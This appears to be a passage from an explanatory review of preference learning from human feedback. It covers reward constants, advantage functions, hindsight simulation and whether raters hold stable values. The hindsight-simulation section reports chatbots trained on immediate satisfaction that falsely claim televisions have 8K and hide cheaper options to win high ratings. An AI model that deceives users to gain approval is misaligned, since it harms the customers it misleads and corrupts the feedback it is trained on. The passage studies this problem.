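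A negative constant causes the opposite problem. Suppose a van on white road is one move from a sheep and 12 moves from the destination. Under the true rewards, it should drive to the destination, for a total of 39. If c is −10, each plain step gives −11, reaching the destination gives 40 and hitting the sheep gives −60. The drive to the destination then totals −81, so the van does better by hitting the sheep.

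This matters only if the agent can affect how long the task lasts. If every run has the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to every plan, so their order doesn't change. Many researchers force tasks to a fixed length, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Knox and colleagues suspect this practice is partly a response to the score model's poor results on tasks of variable length.

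Opportunity cost avoids the problem because it depends on which moves are best. If a constant makes endless driving better than finishing, it also changes the opportunity cost of driving towards the goal, so the model's predictions no longer match raters' choices.

### Pairs in which one path ends early

The algorithm can detect the constant c if the segments differ in length. When a path ends early, the researchers fix the reward for all later steps at 0, so the constant applies only to the moves the van made. For segments of m and n moves, the constant changes the difference in score by c(m − n).

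Suppose one van reaches the destination in one move and another takes two plain steps first. Their scores are 50 and 48, so the score model predicts that 88 per cent of raters will pick the quicker one. Adding a constant c of 2 for each move changes the scores to 52 and 54, and the prediction falls to 12 per cent. If most raters choose the quicker van, that is good evidence against this constant. Knox and colleagues included pairs like this in the second batch of their 2022 data.

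They also included pairs in which one path ends and the other doesn't, which provide less information about the constant. If one van reaches the destination in a single move and the other takes three plain steps, the true gap is 53, and with a c of 2 it is 49. In both cases the model gives a probability near 1 that raters will pick the van that reaches the destination, so the two sets of rewards fit about equally well.

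Such pairs can still help while the algorithm is learning. The algorithm can fit a preference for the destination by raising the weight for the destination, lowering the weight for road, or both. If it adjusts all its weights a little at a time, it will probably do both, and a lower weight for road makes endless driving less rewarding. But when raters prefer three plain steps to a segment that ends at a sheep, the algorithm lowers the weight for sheep and raises the weight for road. A dataset with many sheep and few destinations could therefore make the van more likely to drive forever. This would fit Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' view that the score model needs both kinds of ending.

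The researchers generated most paths from random moves, and three random moves will rarely reach the destination, although one path ended early in 72 of the training experiment's 500 pairs. They suspect that the dataset lacked some of the pairs that the score model needs.

To test this, the researchers added 50 pairs in which one path reaches the destination in fewer than three moves and the other doesn't end. No rater saw these pairs, which were labelled using the score model and the true reward function. Learning with the score model then produced near-optimal driving more often for every group and training set size. The added pairs made little difference to learning with the opportunity-cost model, as expected.

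This is good evidence that missing pairs limited the score model, but it doesn't show that score training improves rewards. The control group's rewards also improved, and the researchers do not discuss whether the score-trained group did better than the control group once both had the extra pairs. The missing pairs alone also can't explain why the score-trained group originally did worse, since both groups had labelled the same 500 pairs. With ten raters per group, that difference may be chance.

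The labels on the extra pairs came from rewards that a designer wouldn't know. But almost anyone would prefer reaching the destination to three more moves on the road, so real raters would probably have given the same answers. Asking them to label 50 such pairs would have been a more realistic test and fairly little work, since one rater labels that many in these experiments.

The same issue casts doubt on the most favourable result for score. In the display experiment, after the researchers cut both datasets to the same size, the score group would have had about 830 pairs with an early ending and the control group 375. That difference could have made the score group's rewards better even if the display had no effect. It would also explain why the control group caught up at the largest training set, where it had many early endings too.

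The display result for opportunity cost is more trustworthy. That group also had more early endings than the control group (about 730 after the cut), but Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that removing early endings from human data did not harm learning with opportunity cost, though it severely harmed learning with the score model.

The transfer experiment is harder to fit into this account, because score training improved the rewards there. One possible reason is that the space game tolerates more error in the learned rewards. Every step in it carries a net penalty of at least 2, even a step onto a gold nugget in open space, so adding a small positive constant can't make endless flying rewarding. In the delivery game, a coin on white road cancels the whole penalty for a step.

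### Other ways to fix the constant

Setting the reward after the end of a task to 0 assumes that raters place no value on the time afterwards. Knox and colleagues point out that a rater may prefer a van to finish early because it can then make another delivery. The algorithm would wrongly infer that she dislikes driving. Other researchers have set the constant by normalising the learned rewards or by penalising large weights. These methods also favour some plans over others, and Knox and colleagues advise researchers to state the bias their method introduces.

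Longer segments might also help. In simulations on 30 maps with segments of 1 to 20 moves, the score model learned better from longer segments when the simulated choices contained no noise. At 20 moves, it did about as well as the opportunity-cost model. This may be partly because longer segments are more likely to reach an ending. But real raters find long segments harder to compare.

### Good driving from the wrong model

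Choices that break the assumed rule can also produce good behaviour. In the training experiment, the score model learned good rewards from raters taught to judge by opportunity cost, but often failed with raters taught to judge by score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that an earlier result by Knox's group may explain this.

As Knox and colleagues showed in 2023, when raters choose by opportunity cost, the score model learns opportunity costs with the sign reversed, because those are the numbers whose sums best explain the choices. Researchers call this the *optimal advantage function*:

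A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

In the corridor, moving right first has an advantage of 0, and moving left first has an advantage of −1. The advantages along a plan can't add up to more than 0, and a van reaches 0 by always making a best move, so an agent that uses exact advantages as if they were rewards still drives well.

An agent may even learn faster from the advantages than from the true rewards. The true reward for a step towards the goal is −1, and the agent has to discover by trial and error that 50 points follow later. The advantage already includes those later points. In 100 simulated maps, Knox and colleagues found that agents needed less experience with learned advantages than with the true rewards. An algorithm had learned those advantages from 100,000 noiseless choices.

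When advantages are treated as rewards, small errors can stop the van from finishing. Moving between two coin cells in the corridor has an advantage of exactly 0, because the van can always turn round later and still collect 45. If the algorithm overestimates each of these moves by 0.01, the van gains 0.02 every time it goes back and forth, so it never leaves. If it underestimates them by the same amount, going back and forth loses reward, and the van does better to finish. In 73 of the 75 simulated runs where treating advantages as rewards changed performance, the sign of the reward from the most rewarding loop correctly predicted whether the change would help or hurt.

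The constant matters here too, since adding it to every move changes the total for every loop. Knox and colleagues found that including steps after the end of a task, with their reward fixed at 0, brought the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. They therefore still warn that the agent may become arbitrarily biased towards finishing or carrying on.

This can only partly explain the human data. In the 2023 simulations, the algorithm could store a separate number for each move from each cell. In the tests on raters' choices, it had only one weight for each feature of the map. Steps along white road towards the goal and away from it have different advantages, but the algorithm has to give them the same number, so it can't learn the full advantage function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

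### Learning the policy directly

If the learned numbers are advantages, a designer doesn't need to treat them as rewards, because the agent can take the move with the highest number. Knox and colleagues recommend this over the usual procedure when raters choose by opportunity cost, because it skips a stage of training and because adding an unknown constant to every move's number doesn't change which move has the highest.

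Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, also does not learn a reward function. It needs no repeated estimates of the best achievable scores, which removes much of the practical reason for preferring score, namely its simpler algorithm.

The method depends on raters judging by opportunity cost, so steering them to judge that way might help it. The steering experiments did not test this. Every test involved learning a reward function first, and a display or lesson that improves those rewards may not improve a directly learned policy by the same amount.

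Skipping the rewards and learning only a policy also has a drawback. Knox and colleagues suggest that someone might still want a reward function because it may carry over better when the way the environment works changes. If a road in the delivery game closes, a designer who has learned what coins, brick and the destination are worth can compute a new route, whereas a policy only specifies which way to turn on the old map.

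They also use the advantage function to reinterpret how developers train chatbots. Developers usually treat each answer as a separate task and train the model towards the answer with the highest learned score. Ignoring later turns in this way is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but an advantage already reflects how the answer affects those turns, so picking the highest score is correct. The training procedure is the same under either interpretation.

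The difference would matter if developers wanted a reward function for a whole conversation or a long task. They would then have to add up its outputs over many steps, and an error in the constant could make an agent stop too soon or carry on for no reason. Learning rewards under the opportunity-cost model would avoid that problem, but the known method requires estimating the optimal advantage for every candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues describe this as a research challenge for tasks as complex as those of language models.

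## Showing evaluators the simulated consequences of an AI's advice

Chatbot raters usually compare two complete answers to the same prompt. If nothing follows the answer, judging by score and judging by opportunity cost lead to the same choices. Suppose a rater would give answer A a reward of 3, answer B 1 and the best possible answer 5. The scores of A and B are 3 and 1, and their opportunity costs are 2 and 4. A is better by 2 either way, so both models predict that 88 per cent of raters will pick it.

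Both answers respond to the same prompt, so V* cancels, as it does for paths that start from the same cell, and the change in expected return also gives a gap of 2. Teaching raters one of these rules instead of another would not change their choices here, so the results from the delivery game don't carry over directly to chatbots.

Most conversations continue after the answer being rated. A clarifying question may be worth little in itself but lead to a much better answer later, so a rater who looks ahead could prefer it when one who judges only the present answer would not. But the algorithm learns the same score for each answer under either rule. Knox and colleagues note that even the discount factor has no effect on what the score model learns from single answers, so we can't tell from the choices how much later turns should count.

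### Half-finished answers and long conversations

The preference models' predictions differ again when raters compare several steps in a row. A chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but Knox and colleagues count the whole answer as a single action because the person sees and responds to the finished text. A segment of several actions would be several exchanges in a conversation, or a series of steps by an AI agent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, developers had not yet widely used multi-turn comparisons in training.

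The difference can also appear within one answer if raters judge unfinished reasoning. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) consider comparisons between partly completed chains of reasoning. If only a correct final answer is rewarded, two half-finished solutions to a maths problem both score 0, yet a person may clearly prefer the more promising one. Kim and colleagues compare the best result achievable before a step with the result expected if the model that took the step continues in its own way. Assmus and colleagues similarly propose that raters imagine the observed agent continuing as before. Kim and colleagues report consistent gains on maths benchmarks and human preference data, which support their training method but are only indirect evidence of how people judge.

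### Foresight and hindsight

Raters can also misjudge even a single answer, because the value of advice depends on what happens after someone follows it. Raters who give feedback straight after the conversation have to predict what will happen, and the chatbot's own words can make them too optimistic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens as a result, and the evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback. The 2024 workshop version of *RLHS* argued that delaying feedback would also help, but waiting for real outcomes is slow and exposes people to the effects of bad advice.

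Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. One chatbot falsely lists a set as 8K, and she buys it. Another tells her the truth, and she leaves. A suitable purchase at the lowest price is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If she is 90 per cent sure that the set is 8K, she expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it.

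| | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, she buys | 0.8 | −1 |
| True answer, she leaves | 0 | 0 |

The *foresight value* is the utility the evaluator expects, given what she believes after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is the expected utility when the facts come from a world model, a program that predicts what happens next, rather than from her beliefs. If evaluators follow the logistic rule, 69 per cent prefer the false answer when they rely on foresight, and 27 per cent prefer it when they see the outcome.

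In both columns, the conversation influences what the customer does. With foresight, it also influences her prediction of how the purchase will turn out. A designer can prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

Foresight value is similar to the believed future value in Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return. Their algorithm learns the rater's belief from her choices, whereas hindsight simulation replaces that belief with a simulated outcome. Learning the belief would probably be difficult here, because a persuasive chatbot can change what the rater expects from one answer to the next, and their theorem assumes this doesn't happen.

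### What the theorem covers

Liang and colleagues prove that feedback gets closer to ideal feedback as evaluators see further ahead. The theorem assumes that rewards have an upper and a lower limit, that each later step counts for less by a constant factor γ, and that evaluators choose by the logistic rule. The two outcomes they compare must also start from the same information. After N steps of hindsight, the difference in value that drives the choice is then off by at most

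γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a γ of 0.9 and rewards that range over 1 point, the limit is 9 without hindsight, about 3.1 after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50.

This formula bounds the error from stopping the simulation too early, but it doesn't account for a simulator that gets the outcome wrong. Liang and colleagues argue separately that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because those errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user.

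### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each task has ten categories, such as televisions and laptops in the shop. A customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features, and requires one particular feature. A product description presents each feature positively, negatively or not at all, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. The chatbot has the full list of features, but the customer has to ask about them. The researchers also varied whether she could see the prices and whether she wanted the cheapest suitable option.

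The advisers were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, open-weight language models from Meta that are small by 2026 standards. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. As the customer, it talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and then chose the shop with the more satisfactory service. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons per task for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 further examples.

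In the immediate-feedback condition, the simulated customer judged the service before learning how her purchase turned out. With partial hindsight, she first learned some of the outcome, such as whether the item she bought had the feature she needed. With full hindsight, she learned all of it, including facts about the items she didn't buy.

The researchers measured the customer's *true utility* separately from her satisfaction. If she buys a suitable item,

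true utility = lowest price of a suitable item / price she paid

If the cheapest 8K television costs $500 and she pays $800 for another 8K set, her utility is 500/800, or 0.625. An unsuitable purchase gives −1, however cheap it was, and buying nothing gives 0. Overpaying is therefore a fairly minor problem under this scoring, since someone who pays three times the necessary price still scores higher than someone who buys nothing.

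### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The figures below are for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. The researchers trained the chatbot either through a learned reward model or directly from the comparisons.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
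|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, because every other outcome has a utility of 0 or more. The customers still rated the service about 4.9 out of 5. In one example, a customer asked for 8K resolution, and the chatbot said two televisions had it when neither did. After training with partial hindsight, the chatbot correctly said that none of the options had 8K.

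The improvement is large, but 0.18 is only slightly better than never buying anything. Partial hindsight also leaves the chatbot a way to mislead people. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot presents the $950 one as the only suitable option, and she buys it. The simulated outcome confirms that her dishwasher has adjustable racks, but she never learns about the cheaper model, so she has no reason to complain. Her utility is 770/950, or 0.81.

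Full hindsight would reveal the cheaper dishwasher. Liang and colleagues report that partial hindsight narrowed the gap between satisfaction and utility, and that full hindsight aligned the two. In the restaurant and course tasks, which used Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility substantially.

The researchers also tested whether the shopping training affected honesty elsewhere. They ran Llama-3-8B on public benchmarks without any further training:

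| Benchmark measure | Original model | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, average accuracy on hallucination tasks | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, change in answers when the user's preferences change (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, share of privacy-sensitive requests refused | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| HaluEval, accuracy at spotting false answers to questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

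Hindsight training did better than immediate feedback in every row, and it also raised accuracy on a third benchmark, TruthfulQA. Its gains over the original model vary more. On HaluEval, it helped almost entirely by avoiding the damage that immediate feedback did, and even 0.58 is not far above guessing between yes and no. The researchers give no margins of error for these figures. A chatbot that has learned to admit when a product feature is unspecified may have become more cautious in general, which would help on several of these tests.

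### Two hundred shoppers

The human study had 200 participants, recruited through Prolific. Each was assigned one of ten shopping scenarios with a requirement such as 8K resolution. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and the chatbot gave replies the researchers had generated in advance.

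Participants decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction. Those who had bought something then found out whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the item. Liang and colleagues call the share of buyers who returned it the regret rate, which is unrelated to regret in the sense of opportunity cost.

| | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Partial-hindsight chatbot |
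|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, so training on their first ratings would barely have favoured the one that served them much better. Among users of the immediate-feedback chatbot, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility (p = 0.47).

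The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is the most direct evidence here that outcome information changes people's judgements. Being asked for a second rating might lead some people to change their answer regardless of what they had learned, but that can't explain the drop, because the other group's average hardly changed (p = 0.90).

The p-values for the differences in utility and the second rating are both about 4 × 10⁻⁸. They are calculated as if the 200 participants were independent, but people in the same scenario faced the same products and drew on the same prepared replies. The ten scenarios are a much smaller sample. Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight chatbot consistently did better when they compared scenario averages. If it did better in all ten, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times, the result probably holds for shopping tasks of this kind.

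However, none of these people's ratings were used to train a chatbot. People in the study fared better with a chatbot trained on simulated hindsight, but all the training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers compared the model with people in ten training scenarios, with 30 participants each. The model's choice of shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions, such as buying or leaving, matched people's in 95 per cent of cases.

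Ten matches out of ten would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement were 75 per cent. Taking the majority's choice also hides how many people disagreed, which is information a reward-learning algorithm needs. Liang and colleagues do not mention showing these participants any outcomes, so the check seems to support using the model to judge immediate service more than using it to judge with hindsight.

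### When the simulator is wrong

An evaluator who trusts a false outcome may be worse off than one who knows she is guessing. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose the simulator wrongly reports 8K resolution for a random share e of unsuitable televisions. In the example of the shop without 8K sets, the average apparent value of a purchase based on the false claim is

e × 1 + (1 − e) × (−1) = 2e − 1

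The truthful answer is worth 0, so its average value is still higher as long as e is below one half. This may be why hindsight simulation also worked with a weaker simulator. When the researchers used the small assistant's own model to simulate outcomes, training through a reward model produced a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

Systematic errors are more serious. If the simulator always treats one brand's products as having 8K, a chatbot gets good feedback for recommending that brand to everyone who needs 8K. Keeping the simulator separate from the conversation removes the chatbot's incentive to distort the simulator's predictions, but not its incentive to steer customers towards products the simulator overrates. The experiment with the smaller simulator doesn't test this, because the researchers changed the simulator model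 without introducing errors of a known kind. They could have reversed the simulated outcomes for a fixed share of products, first at random and then for one brand, to find out when hindsight stops helping.

A later study of a different task found that errors of this kind can grow during training. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a language model proposes research ideas, and its reward comes from a simulator's predictions of how they would perform. When the simulator stayed fixed, the gap between its predictions and real results rose sharply after 64 training steps and reached about 2.0 by step 96. Periodically recalibrating the simulator against real experiments kept the gap below 1, and it had fallen to 0.17 by step 128. Hindsight simulation would probably need similar checks against real users' outcomes.

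The method would also be harder to use outside shopping. A product list shows whether a television has 8K, but the effect of career advice may take years to appear and depend on many later decisions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage situations will need simulations that adapt to the context. They also suggest tailoring outcomes to individual users, since people can value the same result differently.

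*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also warns that optimising for users' immediate satisfaction may push chatbots towards appeasing people instead of giving accurate advice. This supports the concern about immediate feedback, but it is not evidence that hindsight simulation solves the problem. Liang and colleagues published their paper in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, and there seems to be no independent test of hindsight simulation so far.

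### Facts without a rule

The opportunity-cost display in the delivery game showed raters a number that already combined the facts with the values they were supposed to apply. Hindsight simulation shows them facts, such as a television's real resolution, and lets them decide how much those facts matter. It avoids the circularity of the true opportunity-cost display because the designer doesn't need to know the rater's reward function. The designer does need a good model of the world and of what people will do with the advice.

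Hindsight simulation leaves raters free to decide how to choose between behaviours. A customer who learns that her television lacks 8K can still prefer the chatbot that was more pleasant to talk to. But the designer has to choose which facts to show, and that choice can push raters towards a particular rule. A customer who sees only what happened after she bought the $950 dishwasher can judge the result but not what she gave up. If she also sees the $770 model, she can work out that she lost $180, which is effectively an opportunity cost.

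Showing evaluators a simulated outcome also makes their judgement depend partly on luck. Suppose a simulator draws one outcome for each piece of advice, and an investment has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. The investment loses about 9 on average, so the advice to keep the money is better. But 99 evaluators in 100 see the gain, and under the logistic rule 73 per cent of those will prefer the advice to invest. The worse advice therefore wins about 72 per cent of the comparisons, even though every simulated outcome was accurate. Collecting more such comparisons would not change this, but showing each evaluator the range of possible outcomes and their probabilities might.

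## Whether raters have a fixed judgement that the screen only helps them express

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change raters' choices without changing what raters value. Their case rests on two premises:

1. A rater has a reward function that stays the same whatever the screen shows.
2. The display, lesson or question changes only how she turns that reward function into choices.

If both premises are true, choices that fit the assumed preference model better should reveal the rater's reward function more accurately. This can still fail for technical reasons, such as a constant that the score model can't detect. But if either premise is false, the algorithm may learn values that the rater didn't hold before she saw the screen.

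The first premise requires only that a rater places a stable value on each feature of a route, such as a coin, a brick road or the destination. It still holds if she forms her judgement of two routes in the half-minute or so she spends comparing them, as every rater does, since nobody has an opinion of the pair beforehand. It is easy to believe that raters have stable values for coins, but harder to believe this about honesty or tact.

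### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on two older lines of research to argue in *Position* that many of the answers developers collect from raters are not preferences.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people often gave quite different answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Many seemed to have no opinion. Survey researchers call answers given without a real opinion *non-attitudes*, and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

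Totals can hide whether people have fixed judgements. Suppose 60 per cent of people pick answer A in both January and June. They may all have firm views, or each may be answering at random with a 60 per cent chance of picking A. In the second case, only 52 per cent would give the same answer twice (0.6² + 0.4²). A researcher can tell the two cases apart only by comparing each person's answers.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others developed the other line of research, on *constructed preferences*. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. For example, people may choose A over B but score B higher when they rate each on a scale. They also respond differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate", which describe the same outcome.

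A number on a rating screen makes one consideration more noticeable. If the rater has fixed values, this can correct an oversight. If she is forming her preference as she rates, the number influences what she comes to prefer, and there is no earlier preference to compare the result with.

Non-attitudes cause a simpler problem. Suppose 100 raters have no view on two answers and split evenly. The algorithm learns a reward gap of 0, just as it would if they all thought the answers equally good. Now the designer displays a cost beside each answer, and 75 raters pick the one with the lower cost, which is about as often as delivery raters followed the numbers. The algorithm learns a gap of 1.1. The model fits these choices well, even though the gap comes from the designer's decision to display the costs.

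The training experiment may be an example. Raters who had learned to judge by score answered "can't tell" far less often than control raters. This is harmless in the delivery game, because the price list implies an answer and the lessons taught raters to find it. Without a price list, the same drop could mean that raters had started answering without having a view.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. Each row gives one person's scores for the same response on different occasions.

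| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | A view formed from whatever is noticeable at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or carelessness | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
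| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for agreeing that a person who leads an insurrection can't be good |

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, treating constructed preferences with caution, and fixing the task where it causes artefacts. Only genuine preferences would count fully as training data.

To tell the kinds apart, they propose four checks on consistency. A researcher can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the options, or compare a rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. For repeated choices between two options, the measure is

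temporal consistency = repeated pairs answered the same way / all repeated pairs

Guessing would produce a value near 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores within about 15 points of each other can count as the same.

None of these checks detects a difference in how raters understand the question. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would look consistent, and a developer could mistake their disagreement for a difference in values.

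In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20 per cent) that the same person gave to similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of those 136 pairs involved identical responses, so some of the other differences may have been reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 pairs in which the responses were identical and came from the same chatbot. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

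Those proportions apply only to cases selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The researchers also classified cases partly by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, which partly explains why they attributed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic exchanges to non-attitudes.

Their test of rewording is more informative. In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness, they found three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words. In 71 per cent of 281 comparisons, the rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17 per cent they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Rewording therefore made little difference to most judgements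 of harm, but it changed a sizeable minority of them.

The less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not just random noise. Part of the link may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything above 85 can rarely give two ratings more than 15 points apart. The researchers also considered inattention, but report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

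The display experiment in the delivery game was in effect a consistency check of this kind. Every group answered the same question, but their choices moved towards whichever number the researchers displayed. Someone who knew nothing else about the raters might conclude that they were constructing their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can reply that the raters were applying one set of values by different rules, but only because they know what those values were.

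### Ratings as answers to a survey

Serena Booth, who co-authored the steering experiments, also co-authored *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026), a critique of how developers collect preferences. The paper compares RLHF to survey research, because RLHF gathers and combines people's judgements, and to content moderation, because those judgements determine which outputs a system may produce. It argues that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour and then filter out or merge the raters' disagreements.

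D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that current methods, judged as surveys, fall short in several ways, including construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure) and the definition of the population (whose views the answers represent). The delivery studies illustrate the second problem. In the first question experiment, the researchers removed more than half the recruits, mostly to ensure that those who remained understood the game. This is sensible if everyone is meant to apply the same price list, but if the question were about morality, a similar filter could remove people because they disagreed with the designer.

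Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this work and agree that ratings are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable underlying preferences. This is hard to reconcile with their first premise. They also write that feedback reflects both a person's latent preferences and the interface used to collect it. That position is more defensible, but it leaves open how much each contributes.

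A 2025 paper by Buyl and colleagues found that raters have substantial discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that their judgements often vary. Training raters can reduce this variation. But if two raters start to agree after a lesson on what "harmless" means, a developer who sees only their agreement can't tell whether they shared the same values all along or one of them set her own view aside to follow the lesson.

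### People who know they are training an AI

The second premise is doubtful if small changes in the situation can affect more than the rule people use to choose. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested one such change, in which some participants believed an AI would learn from their choices. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Each participant responded to 24 proposed splits of $10, which offered them between $1 and $6. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people.

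In the first experiment, 110 participants learned that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and 103 heard nothing about training. Those who believed they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less (p = 0.01), but not more of the larger offers.

The second experiment added a group of 107 people whose AI would face only other participants. They also rejected more low offers than the 101 people in the control group (p < 0.001). Their rejection rate did not differ significantly from that of the 127 people who expected to meet the AI themselves, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the result.

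Participants sacrificed little by rejecting an offer. Their bonus was 5 per cent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer meant giving up a 1 in 24 chance of 15 cents. The groups that believed they were training an AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round, while the control group did not, so some of the effect may come from a feeling of being watched.

People with fixed values could behave this way. When an AI learns from people's responses, rejecting an unfair offer may make its future offers fairer, so someone who always cared about fairness has a new reason to reject. Her values haven't changed, but her choice no longer shows which offers she would normally accept. Similarly, a chatbot rater might pick the answer she thinks everyone should get instead of the one she would want herself.

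A later result is harder to reconcile with fixed values. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same shift across five experiments. They then invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up their new behaviour. If they had rejected offers only to influence the AI, they should have gone back to accepting more.

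Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. Some participants may instead have doubted what they were told or wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. On any of these explanations, people can keep responding differently after the reason for doing so is gone, even though nobody in the study was trying to change their values.

It also matters whether people make such changes deliberately. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) used three experiments with the game from the 2024 study to examine how much people deliberate, contrasting an intuitive response driven by social norms with a calculated attempt to gain. A clear instruction might reverse a calculated response, but it would probably have less effect on an intuitive one.

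### When the researchers taught the values

These doubts are much weaker for the delivery game, where raters learned the price list beforehand and had no earlier opinions about brick roads that a screen could change. It seems reasonable to assume that a coin was worth 1 to them throughout a short session.

The comprehension survey gives this some support. Raters took it after the comparisons, so those who passed still understood the game after seeing the displays or taking the lessons. But if an intervention had confused some people about what the van should do, they would probably have failed the survey, and the researchers would have removed them. There is no sign of this in the training experiment, where neither set of lessons led to more exclusions than the control condition.

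Having raters drive the van again at the end would be a more direct check. A rater who has learned to judge by score may pick a van that stays among the coins over one that heads for the destination. If she still drives straight to the destination herself, the lessons have changed her answers but not what she wants the van to do.

Researchers can interpret the delivery choices this way because they know the reward for each move. Without that knowledge, a change in the rule raters judge by can look identical to a change in what they value. Knox's group showed in 2023 that a rater who judges by opportunity cost makes the same choices as one who judges by score and whose rewards equal the first rater's optimal advantages. If the reward function can assign a separate reward to every move, no number of choices can tell the two raters apart.

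When nobody knows the true rewards, researchers can't measure conformance, only how well the *learned* rewards predict raters' choices. These predictions would improve if a display helped raters apply their own values consistently, but also if they all adopted the values built into the display.

### A contested answer with a cost beside it

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his elderly father into a care home. The father wants to stay in his own house but has started having falls. Answer A advises respecting the father's wishes, and answer B advises the move. The screen shows a harm score of 4 beside A and 1 beside B. To calculate those scores, someone had to decide how to weigh a year of independence against a broken hip.

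A rater who leaned towards A picks B after seeing the number. Perhaps she already cared that much about safety, and the number helped her see what followed from her own values. Perhaps it led her to give safety more weight. She may have had no settled view and assumed that the number was right. Or she may have taken the high cost as a sign that falls are very likely, which would change her beliefs but not her values. The computer stores the same label in all four cases.

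Showing the rater the same pair a month later without the costs would help, but the result could be hard to interpret. If she goes back to A, she may have followed the number the first time without agreeing with it, or she may agree with it but be unable to do the calculation on her own. If she stays with B, her values may have changed, or she may just remember her earlier answer.

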